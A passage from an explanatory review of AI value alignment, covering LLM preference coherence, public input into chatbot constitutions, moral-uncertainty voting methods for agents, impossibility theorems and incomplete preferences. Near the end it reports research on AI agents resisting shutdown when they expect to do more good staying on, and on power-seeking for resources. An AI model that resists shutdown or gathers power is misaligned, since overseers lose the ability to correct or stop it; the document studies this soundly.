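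The models may have been predicting what a school essay or Reddit post usually contains, without any change in their own preferences, and Trhlik and colleagues leave this possibility open. Either way, a test in one setting gives people who rely on a model's decisions limited assurance about its decisions in another.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence by making outcomes gradually better. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. When models compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. The models then compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a better version over an unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version, but on average only 59.5 per cent of the sequences had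 no reversals. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54 per cent. Reasoning raised these scores to 59 and 74 per cent.

A model fails this test if its seven win rates show a single small dip, so a model that is nearly indifferent will often fail by chance. But a model that always picks the unrelated statement passes, because its win rates never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 got the best score, 80 per cent, and its win rates were notably flat, so its score may partly reflect unresponsiveness rather than coherence. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that every model has a precise utility for each outcome.

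The preferences may also have little effect on what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) promised models that good work would earn them outcomes they had ranked highly. The models' work was no better than when they were offered outcomes they disliked or nothing at all. This is evidence that the models weren't pursuing those outcomes, though they may also have doubted that anyone would keep the promise. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty predict their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do.

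Some assistants use a language model to estimate how much their user values things, but these estimates can be inconsistent. If a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $20 for a lamp, it should estimate that they would pay $8 to swap the mug for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such combinations and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. An assistant that fits a utility function to such answers may choose differently depending on which question it asked.

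### Retraining a model towards a simulated assembly

If a model's preferences are objectionable, developers can try to replace them. Mazeika and colleagues proposed using the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss an issue and try to reach agreement. They simulated an assembly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, the model played six citizens, whose age, job, income and other characteristics came from American census data, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. They then trained a smaller Llama model to match the votes on about 10,000 questions. On new questions, the smaller model's agreement with the simulated assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

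The experiment shows that developers can shift a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target, and that the shift extends to questions the model wasn't trained on. It provides little evidence about what the public wants, because no member of the public took part. The researchers made each simulated citizen either a Democrat or a Republican, with equal probability, and included no independents. They also told the model not to assume that Democrats were far left or that Republicans were moderate. That instruction probably moved the assembly to the right, and a different one would have produced different "public" values. Mazeika and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

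### Gabriel's case for fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for principles that people can accept as fair despite their different moral beliefs. He argues that developers shouldn't try to find the one true morality and build it into their systems, because even if there is one, people disagree about it in good faith, and a company that imposed its own view would be ruling over people who have reason to reject it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, similarly argue that combining people's values is a question of ethics and social choice, which optimisation alone can't answer.

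Gabriel discusses three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people with different beliefs already support for their own reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. The second is to consider what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, a thought experiment the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting, discussion or other methods from social choice theory.

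The debt example shows how much these procedures can differ. Human rights probably don't settle which answer a chatbot should give. Behind a veil of ignorance, someone with a 60 per cent chance of being in the first group and a 40 per cent chance of being in the second would choose B, which gives an average utility of 0.66 rather than A's 0.40. Someone who cared only about the worst-off would also choose B, because it gives nobody less than 0.5. A simple majority vote would choose A. People who accept Gabriel's argument therefore still have to agree on a procedure, and they may reasonably disagree about that, just as they do about the answers.

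A chatbot can avoid some of these disputes by asking users what they need and giving different answers to different people. This works well in the debt example because the 40 can have B without taking anything from the 60. It doesn't work when an answer affects someone else, for example when a user asks for help harassing a former partner.

### Asking the public

By 2023, Anthropic was training its chatbot Claude partly on a constitution, a list of written principles that a model uses to judge answers in place of human raters. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements.

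The researchers removed some statements, merged similar ones and turned the rest into principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well in mathematics and language understanding. The two models had similar political leanings.

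Anthropic kept the final say. It decided whom to invite and how to turn the votes into principles. It didn't replace Claude's constitution with the public one, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

In 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The participants ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI considered changes to it, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others.

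A company has good reasons not to promise to adopt whatever the public chooses. A thousand people may overlook a legal duty or a danger that specialists know about, and a majority may want something that would harm a minority. But when the company also picks the participants and the questions, it can accept only the suggestions that suit it and still claim public support. It could reduce this problem by announcing the aggregation rule before anyone votes, publishing every proposal with the votes it received, and explaining each rejection.

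## Agents that hold several moral theories or leave options unranked

A public consultation about a chatbot still produces a single document, which training turns into a single reward. Some researchers think designers who can't agree on a utility function shouldn't have to settle on one. A machine could instead hold several moral theories and follow a procedure for acting when they conflict. Or it could leave some options unranked, in which case no single utility function would describe its preferences.

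Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe how a single reward omits the different respects in which an action can be good or bad. A person choosing between a cigarette and a run can see that the cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy and the run uncomfortable but healthy. A reinforcement learning agent gets one number for each action, so an action can be good in only one respect, and the only justification for it is that it maximised the reward. Even if the designers scored each respect separately before adding up the scores, the agent learns only from the total.

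### Weighting theories by credence

The simplest way to use several theories is to add up their verdicts. The designer gives each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much confidence to place in it, and the credences sum to 1. Each theory also gives every action a score, which philosophers call its choiceworthiness. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, a central method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the standard book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, means picking the action *a* with the highest value of

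c₁ × W₁(a) + c₂ × W₂(a) + …

where each c is a theory's credence and each W(a) is the score that theory gives the action. The calculation is the same as for expected utility, except that the uncertainty is about which theory is right.

The method needs a common scale for comparing the theories. Suppose a designer has a credence of 60 per cent in a theory that ranks action A above action B, and 40 per cent in one that ranks B above A. If the actions differ by one point under each theory, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If they differ by two points under the second theory and still by one under the first, B wins by 0.8 to 0.6. B wins whenever the difference under the second theory is more than 1.5 times the difference under the first. As with Ann's and Ben's utilities, neither theory determines which scale to use.

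Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early paper by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. The agent can ask a companion first, and its best policy is to ask and then do whatever turns out to be ethical. If it couldn't ask, both possibilities were equally likely, and the wrong action earned nothing, killing would have an expected reward of 1.5 and baking 0.5. The agent would then kill, but only because someone set the reward for killing at 3 instead of, say, 0.5.

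### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, looked for methods that don't depend on the scale. They tested them on grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people on the main track. The agent moves one square at a time and can reach a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track with one bystander. They varied X from 1 to 10. The agent had two theories, a utilitarian one that counts everyone harmed and a deontological one, which judges actions by rules and counts only harm that the agent causes.

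| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −X |
| Deontological score | −1 | 0 |

With five people on the track, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman then multiplied the deontological scores by ten, which doesn't change what that theory prefers but raises the threshold to about 71 per cent.

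Ecoffet and Lehman's alternatives treat the theories as voters whose influence should depend only on credence. In Nash voting, each theory is represented by a sub-agent, and all sub-agents get the same budget of votes for the whole episode. A sub-agent can vote for or against any action. Its votes are weighted by its theory's credence, and the action with the highest total wins. Ecoffet and Lehman trained the sub-agents against each other. When an episode contained a single trolley, each sub-agent used all its votes on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When a second trolley followed and the sub-agents couldn't foresee how many people it would threaten, they saved votes if the first stakes were low, so the number of people began to affect the result.

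Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit the X people on the main track. The utilitarian scores for these options are −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores are −4, −1 and 0. When X is five and the agent has equal credence in both theories, the credence-weighted total is −1.5 for diverting and −2.5 for each of the other options. Apart from small training errors, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, because diverting isn't either theory's first choice.

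Variance voting removes the scope for tactical voting. It rescales each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount on average across the situations the agent meets, then adds them up, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. This method compromised between theories, ignored their original scales, and gave more weight to saving people as their number rose. If we treat each episode as a single choice, the agent diverts the trolley from two people only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 84 per cent. The threshold is about 57 per cent for five people and 37 per cent for ten.

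These thresholds depend on which situations the agent meets in training. If X had ranged from 1 to 100, the utilitarian scores would have varied more, the rescaling would have shrunk them more, and saving five people would have required a credence of 93 per cent. An engineer who widened the range just to prepare the agent for more cases would also make five lives count for much less.

Adding an option that every theory rejects can have the same effect. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. The agent never chose this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. By the same calculation, the threshold for saving five people rises from 57 to 89 per cent. Deleting actions that every theory rejects would fix this case, but the problem would return if the agent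 had even a tiny credence in a theory that favours doomsday.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests that no voting method will avoid all these faults. If a method involves no chance, always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, one voter decides everything. Lehman and Ecoffet say in their conference slides that designers can't avoid such trade-offs. The experiments are small, with one training run for each variant, and Nash voting was often unstable.

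In a further version, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. With a standard learning method, it often told the lie and then didn't push, which is worse than doing nothing on the deontological scores and no better on the utilitarian ones. The method had scored the lie as if the utilitarian theory would also determine the next step. This fault would be easy to miss in a philosophy seminar, where a dilemma usually has one step. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed it by scoring each action according to what the agent would actually do next.

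### Lotteries and bargaining

An agent could pick one theory at random for each decision, with probabilities equal to its credences. This avoids Arrow's result but is dangerous when repeated. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.1 per cent in a theory that favours shutting down the internet for ever. If it draws a theory at every step, it has a 63 per cent chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps.

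*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Under the paper's preferred voting rule, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose two theories have equal credences, and one scores three options 0, 99 and 100 while the other scores them 100, 99 and 0. If the delegates all vote for their favourites, each theory gets 50 on average. If they bargain and agree to vote for the middle option, each gets 99. But delegates who refuse to bargain keep their chance of winning, so an option that another theory rates very badly could still be chosen.

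### Who sets the credences

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. The two can differ, since a designer may be 90 per cent sure that deontology is wrong while 30 per cent of the public believes in it. Using the designer's credences relies on the designer's judgement about which theory is true, whereas using a survey shares power among the people affected. They also trained agents across the whole range of credences, so that someone can change the credences later without retraining. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also makes it easier for an owner to adjust the agent's morals to suit the business.

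Someone also has to decide what counts as one theory, because this can change the result of a vote. Suppose each theory has a budget equal to its credence and can cast a number of votes equal to the square root of that budget. With credences of 60 per cent in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology, diverting the trolley wins by 0.77 votes to 0.63. Splitting deontology into two versions that agree about trolleys, with credences of 20 per cent each, gives them 0.89 votes in total, so the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving all theories the same budget and multiplying their votes by credence afterwards.

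Ecoffet and Lehman used short episodes without discounting, but note that each moral theory could have its own discount factor. An agent that ran for years would then face the same conflicts as one that serves both Alice and Bob.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat credences as shares of the population but adjust them to the situation. Their imaginary firefighting robot, FROBO, can save only one of two rooms in a hospital in a blockaded country. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that could save dozens of people if the blockade lasts. Because FROBO can't reliably predict whether the blockade will last, Szabo and Modgil would give utilitarianism less weight when it evaluates the insulin room, but not when it evaluates the patient's room.

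Szabo and Modgil prove that such adjustments can make an agent reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose that, in another case, the utilitarian scores for the two rooms are 10 for insulin and 8 for the patient, and the deontological scores are 1 and 0. Both theories favour the insulin. With equal credences the patient's room scores 4, but if the weight of utilitarianism falls to 9 per cent for the insulin room alone, that room scores only 1.8. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it counts against their method. It probably does, because a poor forecast of how long a blockade will last isn't evidence against a moral theory, and expected utility already allows for that doubt in the probabilities of the outcomes.

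*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that chooses sequences of actions under several moral theories at once. It uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, which considers how each decision would look in hindsight under every possible outcome. The researchers applied it to an old example in machine ethics, whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) adapts a measure from finance, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Users choose which schools of ethics to include and how much moral risk to accept. The method worked on two datasets whose features the researchers could match to moral values, but they expect this matching to be harder with medical or business data. As with cars, the weakness of leaving the choice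 to users is that they can omit the theory that protects everyone else.

### Impossibility theorems as lower bounds on uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems shouldn't rank all outcomes in the first place. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal justice and software that allocates medical resources. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius in population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of them. The simplest theorem uses four conditions, all of which assume that other things are equal:

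- Quality: some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same level of welfare, even one only slightly above the lowest.
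- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

Each condition looks reasonable, but together they rank outcomes in a circle. In the happy population from the quality condition, everyone has a welfare of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a huge number of people at 1 doesn't make things worse. Putting everyone at 2 is then at least as good, if enough people were added. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better. If a life at 3 is barely worth living, the quality condition makes the original population at least as good as this last one, so the last one would have to be better than itself.

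Eckersley also uses a theorem that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One, the Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any very happy population, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Another is that adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with lives worth living.

A machine could avoid the circle by leaving some comparisons undecided, but Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two undecided. If it accepted all three steps from the happy population to the final one, transitivity would require it to rank the final population above the happy one, which violates the quality condition.

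The machine could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. The highest would be exactly 25 per cent if the machine gave equal probability to four rankings that each violated only one condition, with a different condition violated each time. For a circle of *n* steps, the bound is 1/*n*.

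Learning values from people doesn't avoid the theorems. A reward model that gives every outcome a number produces a complete ranking, whether the numbers come from an engineer or from thousands of raters.

Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, often the repugnant one. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one into a machine when there is so little agreement about which to accept. That is reasonable for a system that plans for future populations, but the conditions about adding people don't apply to the liver score, which ranks patients who already exist. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between almost any competing goals, such as freedom and wellbeing. Researchers have proved some impossibility theorems about fairness, but each new field needs its own proof.

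He also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful machines safer, because an agent that isn't sure of its goal has less reason to take power from others. The results of Turner and colleagues suggest some caution. Resources and open options are useful for most goals, so an agent that doesn't know which goal is right may want them even more.

### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a different reason for thinking that one number per option isn't enough. Suppose someone is torn between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. If the two were equally good, adding a free breakfast in Lisbon would make Lisbon better. Many people would still be torn, so the two can't have been equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Other philosophers call them incommensurable and deny that we can compare them.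 A single utility for each option can't represent either view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other.

Such cases may not show up in training data. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that someone who books Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over. A record of the booking doesn't show which. If people split evenly between the cities, a reward model gives them equal rewards, and the free breakfast is then enough to give one city a higher reward. Developers could let people answer that two options are incommensurable, but this would help only if people could distinguish that from being unsure or indifferent.

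In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility as the standard for AI. They argue that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and that developers should align a system with norms negotiated by the people affected and suited to its role, such as that of an assistant. One advantage of such norms is that people already know roughly what to expect of a nurse or an accountant. But norms can also conflict, as when a doctor's AI assistant owes honesty to the patient and discretion to the family, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

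### Whether unranked options can be exploited

Defenders of complete preferences reply that an agent without them can lose by its own standards. Suppose a travel agent program prefers Lisbon with breakfast to Lisbon without, but doesn't rank either against Barcelona. It holds a booking for Lisbon with breakfast. A trader offers Barcelona in exchange, and the program accepts because it doesn't consider Barcelona worse. The trader then offers Lisbon without breakfast, and the program accepts for the same reason, which leaves it with a booking it ranks below the one it started with.

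This money pump is avoidable because an agent is allowed, but not required, to swap two options it doesn't rank. If the program kept what it had unless the alternative was better, it would refuse Barcelona. A more flexible program could remember its choices and never accept anything worse than something it had already given up. It could take Barcelona but would then refuse Lisbon without breakfast.

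Memory helps less if preferences are cyclic. Suppose a program has a booking for Lisbon, prefers Barcelona to Lisbon, Porto to Barcelona and Lisbon to Porto, and will pay £1 for each improvement. Without memory, it loses £3 each time it goes through all three swaps and returns to Lisbon. With the same rule about past choices, it pays for Barcelona and then refuses Porto, because it gave up Lisbon, which it prefers to Porto. This limits the loss to £1, but the program has turned down a city it prefers to the one it has. If it could choose from all three cities at once, it would prefer another city to whichever one it chose. A program whose preferences are incomplete but not cyclic can always choose an option from a finite list without preferring another option on that list.

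Eckersley's probabilities can produce cycles of this sort. If three rankings are equally likely, each city can have a two-thirds chance of being better than one of the other two and a one-third chance of being better than the other. A machine that always swapped its current city for one more likely to be better would keep cycling through all three.

The memory rule also has drawbacks. Two copies of the program with different histories will make different choices between Barcelona and Lisbon without breakfast, and a reward that depends only on the current state can't train them to do this. The rule fails if someone wipes the program's memory between trades, and many AI agents start each task without a record of the last one. Some critics add that a program that follows the rule for long enough will behave as if it had a complete ranking. That may be true of a single run, but the apparent ranking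 would depend on which offers came first, so it wouldn't help much in predicting the next run.

### Whether advanced AI would become an expected utility maximiser

Some writers expect advanced AI to end up maximising expected utility even if nobody designs it to. They argue that developers will work hard to make systems competent, and that a competent system won't let others exploit it. If only expected utility maximisers are safe from exploitation, the system will act like one. The philosopher Adam Bales examined this argument in a paper. According to Harris's summary, Bales thinks that AI may not avoid exploitation, that avoiding it doesn't require maximising expected utility, and that we couldn't necessarily predict what a maximiser would do.

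Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity, one of the conditions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome, however unlikely it is. This may be foolish, but the penny buys a lower chance of that outcome, so the payment isn't a guaranteed loss. A system that gave infinite weight to some kind of suffering might behave this way without letting an adversary profit from it.

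The claim about competence is also weaker than it sounds, because training and competition remove only the faults that hurt performance in practice. A system could therefore keep a fault that no trader has the chance to exploit. Even if a system does maximise expected utility, we can predict little from this unless we know its utility function.

None of this proves that advanced AI won't maximise expected utility, and Bales thinks expected utility theory may still be useful as a simplified model. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models had more coherent preferences, but Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence didn't reliably improve with model size.

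### Unranked options and the off switch

Gaps in a machine's preferences might be useful for safety. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's result that, under assumptions that include transitive preferences and planning backwards from the end, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will stop people from pressing its off switch. An agent that didn't rank long runs against short ones would lack this reason to resist. The same source reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in grid worlds to choose at random between runs of different lengths. A grid world is very different from an office network. Designers of an agent that runs a ventilator would also have to decide whether it should have no preference about being switched off.

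*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests dropping continuity as well, which would allow lexicographic utilities. A lexicographic utility compares options on the most important consideration first and uses the others only to break ties. For example, a robot might rank obeying a shutdown instruction above being useful. If it followed that ranking literally, it would give up any amount of usefulness to reduce its chance of disobeying from one in a billion to one in two billion. Someone would therefore have to decide which chances are small enough to ignore.

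### What a machine does when it has no answer

A machine that leaves some options unranked still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for human supervision, choose at random, do nothing, treat the options as equally good, look harder for a clearly better one, or do research to break the tie. He considers none of these ideal.

Asking people is the most attractive approach when there is time and someone suitable to ask. Chang favours it for hard choices because she thinks people settle them by committing themselves to one option, which a machine can't do for them. For a machine that assigns each option a probability of being best, Eckersley suggests taking the most probable option if it leads by a set margin, and asking otherwise. If two options have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the machine would act with a margin of 10 points but ask with a margin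 of 30. Whoever sets the margin decides how many moral mistakes to accept in return for fewer interruptions. It also matters who answers, because a patient's family and the hospital's finance director may want different things.

Tossing a coin seems fair when two patients have equal claims to a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models rarely expressed indecision about such cases, even when they could choose a coin toss, and did so less often than people. Fine-tuning on a few examples often brought the models closer to people. But a designer has to decide how close two claims must be before the machine tosses a coin, when the difference might be five years of life or one dependent child. A weighted lottery needs weights, so the designer again has to solve the problem of setting credences.

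Using a default takes less effort than asking someone and is more predictable than flipping a coin, but it can contain a value judgement. Keeping the current arrangement, for example, favours the people who already benefit from it. If a hospital's software gave every disputed kidney to the patient who had waited longest, it would be ranking those patients by waiting time, and its designers would have to defend that ranking as they would any other utility function.

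If FROBO refused to choose between the rooms, it would let both burn. In the trolley problem, the agent should do nothing under the deontological theory, so an agent that refused to act whenever its theories disagreed would follow deontology every time, even if its credence in that theory was 1 per cent and there were ten people on the track.
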